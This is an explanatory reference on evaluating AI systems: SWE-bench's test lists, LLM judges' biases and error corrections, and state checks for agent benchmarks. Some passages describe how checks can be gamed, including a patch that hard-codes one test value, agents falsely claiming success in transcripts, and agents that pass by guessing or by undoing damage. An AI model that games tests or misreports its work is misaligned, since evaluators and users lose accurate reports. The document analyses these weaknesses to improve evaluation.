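HumanEval problems are self-contained, but most programming work changes software that already exists. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has 2,294 tasks built from the repositories of 12 popular Python projects. A repository is the collection of files that makes up a project, and these averaged 438,000 lines of code. Each task starts from an issue, a user's bug report or feature request. The system has to resolve it with a patch, which is a set of edits to the files. In the first experiments, models wrote the patch in one step after reading a selection of files, and the best resolved 1.96% of the issues. Agents can instead search the repository, edit files and run code. The same grader works for both approaches because it needs only the resulting edits.

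The tests come from the projects' own history. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are changes that developers had proposed. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the developer's fix, which produced two lists for each task:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the fix and passed after it. They check whether a patch resolves the issue.
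- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix. They check whether a patch preserves what already worked.

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. To grade an attempt, the harness restores the original repository, adds the developer's tests, applies the attempt's patch and runs the tests. The attempt passes only if every test of both kinds passes.

Suppose a shop's software reads prices with a function that replaces any comma with a full stop and converts the result to a number. It reads both "12.50" and the European "3,50" correctly, but a user reports that "1,250.00" causes an error because the function turns it into "1.250.00". The developer's fix comes with a test for that price, and two older tests cover the other formats.

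| Patch | "1,250.00" gives 1250 (fail-to-pass) | "3,50" gives 3.5 (pass-to-pass) | "12.50" gives 12.5 (pass-to-pass) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Delete every comma | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Delete commas only if the price also has a full stop | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Return 1250 for the exact text "1,250.00" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass, wrongly |

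Deleting every comma resolves the issue but turns a price written as €3,50 into €350. Only a pass-to-pass test can catch this error. Such damage was common in the first SWE-bench experiments. When Claude 2 received the files that needed editing, 136 of its patches passed all the fail-to-pass tests, but 26 of these broke something that had worked before. Without the pass-to-pass tests, its count of resolved issues would have been 24% higher.

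### What the two lists miss

The last patch in the table would fail on "2,400.00", but it passes because no test covers another price of that kind. The tests also miss a flaw in the sensible patch, which reads the German price "1.250,00" as 1.25, where the old code would have stopped with an error. In a real shop, a wrong price could do more harm than an error message.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer's pull request changed. A patch could break code that those files don't test and still pass, even if another test in the project would have caught the damage.

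The tests measure behaviour, so they give little information about the quality of the code. In one task, Claude 2 had to make a statistical tool accept true-or-false data. Its patch passed the fail-to-pass test and all nine pass-to-pass tests, but it added a new function where the developer had only changed the options of an existing one. Jimenez and colleagues found that model-written solutions were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones, so they warn that tests alone cannot guarantee reliable code.

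Tests can also reject correct solutions, because a test written for one developer's fix may require details that the issue never mentions. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose tests used functions introduced by the fix, since nobody could have guessed the names. Some unfair tests remained, even in SWE-bench Verified, a later version meant to remove them. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the Verified tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different benchmark.

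## Language models as graders

Evaluators often use language models to grade work that, unlike a program, can't be run and tested, such as an essay or legal advice. The model can compare the meaning of an answer with a question, a reference or a list of criteria. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge, or just a judge.

### Four ways to ask for a verdict

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparing every pair takes 15 judgments per question for six systems and 190 for 20 systems. In single-answer grading, the judge gives each answer a score, such as 7 out of 10. This takes only one judgment per answer, but a 7 may mean something different with another judge.

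When the judge has a reference answer, it only has to decide whether two texts agree, so it can accept the synonyms and full sentences that exact match wrongly failed in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues. In SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, the judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If one system gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong, and another gets 40 right, 10 wrong and declines to answer 50, both score 40% overall, but the second is right on 80% of the questions it attempts.

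A rubric divides the judgement into separate criteria. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, doctors wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned positive or negative points to the criteria. A language model judges whether the reply meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

A prompt for grading with a reference could look like this:

```
Grade an answer to a factual question.

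Question: In what year did the Suez Canal open?
Reference answer: 1869
Answer to grade: It opened in November 1869, after ten years of work.

CORRECT: the answer gives the reference year.
INCORRECT: the answer gives a different year.
NOT_ATTEMPTED: the answer gives no year.

Ignore style, length and extra details that do not contradict
the reference. Explain your decision in one or two sentences.
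Then write a last line with GRADE: and one of the three labels.
```

A program then reads the last line of the judge's reply and compares it with the pattern `GRADE: (CORRECT|INCORRECT|NOT_ATTEMPTED)`. The pattern has to match the whole line, because a search for "CORRECT" alone would also match "INCORRECT".

Some of a grader model's replies don't follow the required format. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to mark 210 short science answers against checklists of ten claims, giving a yes or no for each claim. For 30 answers, the program could not extract all ten verdicts. These 30 came from only three of the 15 questions and included every answer to two of them. Leaving out such replies can therefore remove whole questions from a benchmark, while counting them as fails would lower the score for a reason unrelated to the answers.

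### MT-Bench and the judges of 2023

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the first systematic comparison of language models and people as judges. Its benchmark has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and role-play, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers.

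On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes, and people agreed with each other on 81%. These percentages exclude ties and pairs for which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Including both, and counting changed verdicts as ties, lowers agreement to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people. Random choice would give 33%. The often-quoted 85% covers 859 of the 1,343 votes in the fuller comparison. Agreement also rose from about 70% when the models that wrote the answers were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart.

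The researchers then tested for three biases. To test for position bias, they generated two similar answers to each opening question with GPT-3.5 and showed them to the judge in both orders. To test for verbosity bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, which made the answers longer but no more informative.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Preferred the padded answer |
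|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 91.3% |

The evidence on whether models favour their own answers was inconclusive. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

GPT-4 also accepted wrong solutions to mathematics problems that it could solve on its own. In a test of ten questions, each graded twice with the order of the two answers swapped, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 cases. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading reduced this to 6, although it often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. When the researchers had it solve the problem in a separate call and then supplied that solution as a reference, the number fell to 3.

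### What changed by 2026

Later judges have different biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In 50 of the pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of these pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. A single correction for length would therefore help some judges and harm others. But the evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is weak, because −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs.

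Formatting had a larger effect than length. When one answer used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other gave the same content as plain prose, every judge except GPT-4o had a bias towards markdown of between +0.40 and +0.76. GPT-4o's bias was +0.10. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges other than GPT-4o.

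Soumik found almost no position bias, at most 0.04, but the test compared two identical answers, which may have been too easy. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues' judges always called identical answers a tie but showed strong position bias when the answers were only similar. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured position bias on real answer pairs from MT-Bench, using 21 judges and showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 points of that, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Soumik's judges, was off by 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2.

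The two studies' results on length also seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, including the three that strongly preferred longer answers in Soumik's test. Real answers differ in quality as well as length, so a correlation across real answers can miss a preference that appears when only the length changes.

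Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement with people makes judges look too good, and recommend Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51. The correction explains only part of this gap. With chance agreement of one third, the value Norman and colleagues give, 84.9% agreement would mean a κ of 0.77. Their agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while the κ seems to include them. At the same chance level, a κ of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement, close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties included.

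Judges had still improved despite that similarity. JudgeBench, another test in the study, uses questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had a κ of 0.88 on it and the older GPT-4o only 0.31, though the two were close on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts people's preferences well can be poor at finding errors, so evaluators need to test it on the kind of verdict they want. The newest judges in the study date from early 2026, and the researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of several of them, so current judges may do better.

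### A confusion matrix and a corrected score

A confusion matrix separates a judge's two kinds of error. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety law, with official replies from the National Fire Agency as references. The judge, GPT-4o, gave an answer a 1 if it was correct and sufficiently complete, and a 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers also graded a sample of answers that GPT-4o itself had written. The table gives percentages of all answers in that sample.

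| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The judge and the people agreed on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of answers. Chance agreement is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553, so κ is (0.883 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553) = 0.74. The judge passed 62.1% of answers, almost ten points below the 72.0% that people found correct, but neither the agreement rate nor κ measures this difference.

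The error rates explain the difference. The judge passed 0.9/28.0 = 3.2% of the incorrect answers (the false-pass rate a) and failed 10.8/72.0 = 15% of the correct ones (the false-fail rate b). Chae and colleagues give the false-negative rate as 10.8%, which is a share of all answers rather than of the correct ones. A pass from this judge was strong evidence, since only 0.9/62.1 = 1.4% of its passes were false, but a fail was much weaker evidence, since 10.8/37.9 = 28% of its fails were false.

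These rates can correct the score for a larger set that people haven't graded. On all 876 questions, the judge passed 59.0% of GPT-4o's answers when GPT-4o had received the relevant legal documents. If a and b are the same there as in the sample, the Rogan–Gladen correction from the opening section of this reference gives:

p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b) = (0.590 − 0.032)/(1 − 0.032 − 0.150) = 0.68

The corrected score is uncertain because q, a and b are all estimates. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance, where n is the number of answers the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the labelled sample:

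variance of p = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² b(1 − b)/m₁]/(1 − a − b)²

Suppose the labelled sample has 200 answers, 56 incorrect and 144 correct. The standard error is then 3.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 75%. More than half the variance comes from uncertainty in b, so labelling additional correct answers would narrow the interval most.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the same correction to 65,704 pairs of review comments that GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not. The error rates, estimated from 164 labelled pairs, were 3/94 for a and 9/70 for b. The researchers calculated an interval by repeatedly resampling both the papers under review and the error rates.

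### When the correction breaks down

A poor judge makes the correction unstable because any error in q is divided by 1 − a − b. An error of two points becomes 2.4 points for the legal judge but 20 points for a judge whose 1 − a − b is 0.1. In the worst of Fiedler's biology results, where 1 − a − b was about 0.1, the interval for the corrected score covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

Small labelled samples cause similar trouble. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended products and films existed in a catalogue. Only three labelled films were missing from the catalogue, so one error rate was estimated from three cases, and three of the four corrected scores were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that its 48 labelled examples per condition were too few for a precise corrected score.

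Labelling more answers does not help if those answers are harder or easier to judge than the rest. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used error rates from a full set of items to correct scores on easier subsets. Of 35 corrected scores, 30 exceeded 100%, and for 28 of these the whole confidence interval was above 100%. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, but only if a and b stay the same, which they did not on the easier items.

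Correcting judges' scores with one shared set of error rates is especially risky when comparing two models. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler's two judges scored it 4.6 and 3.8 points lower, and the shared correction increased the deficit to 8.9 and 5.7 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges' measured quality did not differ clearly between the models, so there was no sign of a problem beforehand. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimates closer to the true difference but made the intervals much wider.

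Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. With λ = 1, the legal example gives 72.0 + (59.0 − 62.1) = 68.9%. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human grades. In Fiedler's biology comparison, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8. It also needs a labelled sample from each model, so it saves less human work than shared error rates are supposed to.

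### Consistent judges can be wrong

Without human labels, evaluators can check whether a judge gives the same verdict twice, or whether several judges agree. Neither check measures accuracy. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but also the strongest position bias.

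Agreement between different judges can mislead in a similar way. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. All the graders received the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer. Three of the answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the rules don't specify how to grade that omission.

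One examiner gave these three answers 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged between 5 and 8 on these answers and three averaged between 3 and 5. GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.3 but did not consistently score in the strict examiner's range, so no model reproduced that examiner's judgment. The three models that the researchers studied most closely mentioned the missing section in every explanation, but treated it as less serious than the strict examiner did.

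Krippendorff's α measures agreement among graders. It is 1 when they all agree and about 0 when they agree only by chance. It was 0.77 for those three models and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. The models looked much more reliable only because they took the same side in a legal dispute. An evaluator who chose the judge closest to the average examiner would also favour that side. Three answers to one question are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a large panel of models can leave out a view that a qualified expert holds.

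*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar pattern in human rights cases. When grading how comprehensive an analysis was, three model judges agreed with each other more (α = 0.41) than three people did (α = 0.09). Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). This must be partly because the people agreed so little, which makes their average a poor standard.

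Reliability statistics from educational testing have a related problem. One of them, KR-20, measures whether the items on a test tend to rank people in the same order. In its standardised form, it depends only on the number of items K and their average correlation r:

Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r)

Zhu's checklists had ten items with an average correlation of 0.098, which gives a KR-20 (a measure of internal consistency) of 0.52. The judge's verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5223 and error-free verdicts had 0.5231, so the value came mostly from the answers and checklists rather than the judge's errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

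Zhu found the same problem with two statistics that resemble the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions. When the verdicts had no errors, the dependability index was between 0.54 and 0.68, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.85. The index measures how far scores lie from the pass mark, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy allows for the chance that a different set of checklist items would have changed the result. An evaluator needs verdicts known to be correct to learn how often a judge is right.

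### What reduces the errors

Reference answers help most when the judge might otherwise accept a plausible mistake, as in the mathematics test from 2023. But they can also lead the judge to fail correct answers. Chae and colleagues found that their judge often failed answers that were more detailed than a short official reply, because it treated the extra detail as an error. The prompt should therefore specify what an answer may add, and the reference should list the essential facts.

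Narrow yes-or-no criteria make errors easier to find. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so it scored answers too high. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and rewriting those five would take little work. A narrow criterion can also settle a dispute like the one in the Thai exam, but people first have to decide how much a missing citation should lower the score.

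For pairwise comparisons, Soumik tested a prompt that combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning, ran it with the two answers in both orders, and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and could have been due to chance. The best result was 71.0% agreement with ties included.

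Anthropic's guide recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little information. A person can then review those cases, and the evaluator should report how many there were. But models don't always use such an option. In another of Chae and colleagues' tests, models answered multiple-choice questions without a document they needed, and were told to choose "cannot be determined" if the evidence was missing. GPT-4o did so in 72% of cases and four other models in 43% to 54%. The models were answering questions rather than grading, but a judge could be overconfident in the same way.

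All of these remedies need checking against expert labels. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) did this for German legal case analyses, which its judge scored on ten criteria with a reference solution. Three people independently graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. The judge's scores correlated with the human grades at 0.76, and κ was 0.60. Human graders differ too, so perfect agreement would be an unrealistic target. In an earlier study that *BenGER* cites, 23 people graded the same 15 law exams, and the highest and lowest grades for an answer were on average 6.5 points apart on an 18-point scale. *BenGER* therefore also tested whether a judge could replace one of the human reviewers. On solutions written by people, two of the six judges, from different companies, met that standard.

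The experts should grade before they see the judge's verdict. When people in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4 and were then shown its explanation, they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Labels collected after experts see the verdict would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

### Judging an agent by its own account

These remedies assume the judge can see what it is grading. An essay or a legal answer appears in full in the judge's prompt, but a judge that reads only an agent's transcript depends on what the agent looked up and wrote down.

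If the transcript of a flight booking contains an error message, a careful judge can notice that the error contradicts the agent's final claim that it booked the flight. The judges in Advani's study were poor at spotting false claims of success, but stronger judges may do better.

Even a stronger judge can't recover evidence that was never recorded. If an agent tries to make a booking but doesn't check the result, the transcript can be identical whether or not the booking went through. The judge can be given a reference describing the correct booking, or a criterion requiring that it exist, but neither shows whether the booking was made. An expert couldn't tell from the same transcript either, so "Unknown" would be the only justified verdict.

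## Checking the environment after the agent has acted

A query to the airline's database could settle whether the booking was made. Researchers first built such state checks for simulated environments, whose state they could read because they had written the software. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) compares several of these early environments. MiniWoB++, from 2017 and 2018, sets short tasks, such as highlighting a piece of text, on small artificial web pages and reads the result from the page's code and variables. WebShop, from 2022, simulates an online shop and compares the attributes of the product an agent chooses with those in the request. Both return a reward, a number that developers can use to train or test an agent.

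Other benchmarks compared each step an agent took with a recorded human demonstration. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *OSWorld* that this method assumes a single solution and penalises agents that reach the right result another way. A state check avoids this problem by scoring only the final state of the environment.

### From a known start to a verdict

The check itself is one part of a procedure that usually has six steps:

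1. Restore a known starting state, for example from a snapshot, which is a stored copy of everything on a virtual machine.
2. Prepare the task by downloading files, opening programs or adding records.
3. Let the agent act until it declares that it has finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps.
4. Extract the evidence, such as a file, a setting or some rows from a database.
5. Compare the evidence with the task's conditions and return a verdict.
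6. Reset the environment for the next attempt.

In one AndroidWorld task, the agent must send a text message from an emulated phone. Before the agent starts, the harness picks a random phone number and message and empties the phone's message database. After the agent has finished, the harness searches the database for a message with the right number and text, then empties the database again. If an identical message remained from an earlier attempt, an agent that did nothing would pass. The harness also sets the phone's clock to the same minute in October 2023 before each task, so that "tomorrow" always means the same date.

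The check in this task only looks for one matching message, so an agent that sent the message to the right number and then to every other contact would pass.

### Answers and actions in WebArena

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing an online store. Some of their 812 tasks are requests for information. For these, three functions compare the agent's answer with a stored one.

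| Function | Rule | Example of a stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| `exact_match` | The answer equals the stored text | "Samantha Jones", the customer with the most cancellations |
| `must_include` | The answer contains the stored text | "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", the owner of a phone number |
| `fuzzy_match` | GPT-4 judges that the meaning is the same | "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min" |

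These are the matching rules and model graders described in earlier sections, and they have the same weaknesses. For example, `must_include` would pass an answer that listed every one of the shop's customers and their email addresses.

The other tasks ask the agent to reach a certain page or change something on a site. Their checks begin with a locator, a piece of code that finds the relevant content. The locator may query the site's database, call its programming interface or read an element from a web page. The check then tests whether the content meets the task's conditions.

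In one task, the agent must post a question on the forum asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The locator finds the address of the latest post, opens the post and reads its text. The address must contain "/f/nyc", which shows that the post is in the New York forum, and the text must contain "a car in NYC". The verdict is the same whether the agent reaches the forum through a search, a menu or a direct link.

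The check still depends on the wording. The post "Do I need a car in New York City?" fails even though it asks the right question, while "I sold a car in NYC" passes. An agent that posted in the wrong forum first and then in the right one would also pass, because the locator opens only the latest post.

### One correct database in τ-bench

Yao and colleagues compared the whole database with a goal state, so they didn't have to choose which records to inspect. For each τ-bench task, they wrote down the actions that should change the database and used the resulting database as the goal state. The goal also included any strings the agent's messages had to contain.

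In one retail task, the simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. The annotation therefore contains one action, returning the bottle with the refund to a particular credit card, and the required strings are "54.04" and "41.64".

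| What the agent does | Final database | Required strings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle and states both amounts | Identical | Present | Pass |
| Makes the exchange and states both amounts | Different | Present | Fail |
| Returns the bottle and states only the refund | Identical | "41.64" is missing | Fail |
| Returns the bottle, states the refund and says that the exchange would save "about $42" | Identical | "41.64" is missing | Fail, perhaps wrongly |
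| Returns the bottle without asking for confirmation and states both amounts | Identical | Present | Pass, wrongly |

This method works only if each task has exactly one acceptable outcome. If the simulated customer's instructions did not mention a payment method, the customer might choose a different one each time, and a correct agent would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined every task with a success rate at or near zero. Some faults remained, and other researchers later corrected dozens of tasks in τ-bench Verified.

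Evaluators don't always use the full rule. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, note that the main score for most τ-bench tasks now leaves out the additional checks on actions and communication. If an evaluator scores Mei Davis's task by the database alone, an agent can pass without mentioning the $41.64.

### Reliable success and repeated luck

The pass@k measure needs only one success in k attempts, but a customer who wants a refund usually deals with the agent only once. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. If c of n attempts at a task passed, the estimate for that task is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only passes:

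pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose 8 of 10 attempts at a task pass and k is 3. Of the C(10, 3) = 120 groups of three attempts, C(8, 3) = 56 contain only passes, so pass^3 is 0.47. Pass@3 is 1, because with only two failures every group of three includes a pass. The shortcut (c/n)^k gives 0.8³ = 0.51. This shortcut is too high on average, for the same reason that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k is too low.

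The measure distinguishes agents that have the same average. One agent might always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest, while another succeeds half the time on every task. Both have a pass^1 of 50%, but at k = 8 the first still scores 50% and the second 0.4%. Real agents fall in between. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had the same 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

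Newer models still often fail tasks that they solve on other attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, but solved only 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs (its pass^20). Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4%, with a pass^20 of 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% in all 20 runs.

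These measures need independent attempts, so Li and colleagues give each attempt its own copy of the backend. They also need an accurate grader. If a check wrongly failed 2% of good attempts at random, a perfect agent would have a pass^20 of 0.98^20, or 67%. An error that always affects the same tasks does not compound, because it lowers pass^1 and pass^20 by the same amount.

### Files, settings and rows

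A desktop computer has no single database that records everything an agent does. Xie and colleagues' OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary Ubuntu programs, including a browser, an email program, spreadsheets and an image editor. To check each task, a getter retrieves evidence from the machine and an evaluator compares it with the task's conditions.

If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter copies the browser's cookie data from the virtual machine and the evaluator checks whether any of Amazon's remain. For a spreadsheet task, the getter fetches the finished file and the evaluator checks that the table is accurate. When the right answer changes over time, such as the number of citations a researcher has, the getter looks up the current value on the web during grading.

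Much of the difficulty is in getting access to the data that the checks need. Xie and colleagues had to decrypt account information in the Thunderbird email program and open special connections to the browser and the media player. They wrote 134 evaluation functions, and the check for each task took about two hours to develop and examine. They reviewed every check several times, partly to make sure it accepted different correct solutions. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) later applied the same approach to Windows.

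Thirty of OSWorld's tasks are impossible, for example because they require a feature that a program no longer has. The final state doesn't show whether an agent recognised the problem or merely got stuck, so the agent has to declare the task infeasible. An agent that immediately declared every task infeasible would score 8%.

AndroidWorld reads a phone's files, settings and app databases through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for developers. Many Android apps keep their data in SQLite, a common database format, so AndroidWorld can check for a new calendar event or a deleted expense by looking for the corresponding row. Rawles and colleagues prefer this to checking the screen because the check reads the same data as the app, it still works when the layout changes, and one function can serve many apps. For example, a function that tests whether a file exists works for note-taking, file management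 and media playback apps.

Reading the stored data also lets the details of a task vary. AndroidWorld fills its 116 task templates with random names, dates and messages, and the check uses the same values that appear in the agent's instructions. Some tasks still need a screen check. In one, the agent must set a timer without starting it, and the check reads the time from the display.

A screen can also show a change that hasn't taken effect. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 2,910 small tasks with parts of web pages, such as date pickers and tables. In one task, the page has three similar tables, labelled Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter Invoices to show late payments in euros and then click that table's "Apply" button. If it selects both filters but doesn't click the button, the filters don't take effect and the agent doesn't pass the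 check. It must also leave the Orders and Payouts tables unfiltered.

OSWorld is more lenient in some tasks because its harness can save an open file or reopen a program after the agent stops and before the getter runs. This makes the evidence easier to retrieve, but it could also complete a step that the agent forgot. Whether unsaved work should count depends on the request, so the task's instructions should make that clear.

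### Checking that nothing else changed

The two unfiltered tables in ComponentBench are a small example of a broader requirement, that an agent should change only what its task requires. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, applied this requirement to nine simulated apps, including email, shopping and payments. The agent writes code to operate the apps, typically making about ten calls to them per task. According to *ProST* (2025), which also uses the benchmark, AppWorld checks the final database against several handwritten conditions, all of which must hold. Li and colleagues say these tests accept alternative solutions while still detecting changes outside the task.

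*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes one such check in detail. Its 224 tasks use copies of four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The harness records every table before and after the attempt, matches rows by their identifiers, and lists the rows that the agent added, deleted or changed. Each assertion specifies a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields and the expected number of matching rows. An attempt also fails if it makes any change that no assertion covers, unless that change affects only fields on a list of exceptions, such as the time of the last update.

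In one task, a file store contains two copies of a document about Argentina's economic crisis, one in the history folder and one misfiled elsewhere. The agent has to delete the misfiled copy, read the other and, if it mentions Argentina, add the tag "Latin_America". The expected difference is one deleted file and one new tag. An agent fails if it deletes both copies or renames an unrelated folder. But reading a file doesn't change the tables, so an agent passes even if it guesses that the tag applies and adds it without reading the document.

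### Full equality or selected assertions

τ-bench compares the whole final database with a goal, WebArena inspects selected content, and Agent-Diff combines assertions with a rule against other changes. To see how their errors differ, suppose a customer asks an agent to change the delivery address of order 17 to 12 Elm Street. In the table, the assertion accepts both "Street" and "St".

| What the agent leaves behind | Identical to the goal database | Assertion about order 17 | Assertion, and no other changes |
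|---|---|---|---|
| The new address | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The new address, with "St" where the goal has "Street" | Fail, wrongly | Pass | Pass |
| The new address, and order 18 cancelled by mistake | Fail | Pass, wrongly | Fail |
| The new address, and a harmless note that the task's writer did not foresee | Fail, wrongly | Pass | Fail, wrongly |
| The new address, after cancelling order 18 and restoring it exactly | Pass, wrongly | Pass, wrongly | Pass, wrongly |

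Full equality, which requires the entire final database to match the expected one, mainly risks failing agents that completed the task correctly. It suits tasks with one possible outcome and fields that allow no variation, such as an item number or a cabin class. Its advantage is that the person writing the check doesn't have to predict what an agent might damage. Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench does not check for changes to unrelated records, but it does, because it requires the final database to be identical to the expected one.

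Selected assertions suit tasks with many good outcomes, such as finding any free hour for a meeting. Their main error is false passes, because damage outside the chosen records doesn't affect the verdict. Adding a rule against other changes catches that damage, but the writer then has to list every harmless change as an exception. Good attempts fail if the list is too short, and real damage can go undetected if it is too long.

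Evaluators can test a check before they use it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) tested its checking program by deliberately damaging each type of database in the experiment and confirming that the program detected the damage. The program compares data, access rights and settings before and after each attempt, and never uses what the agent says it did as evidence. Such tests reveal false passes, but evaluators also have to run several kinds of correct solutions to find false fails.

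### What an end state can hide

An attempt can include a harmful or forbidden step and still end in the right state. The restored order in the table is one example, because a warehouse might have acted on the cancellation before the agent reversed it. An agent can also read private records it did not need, or ask permission only after acting. None of these makes the final database differ from the goal.

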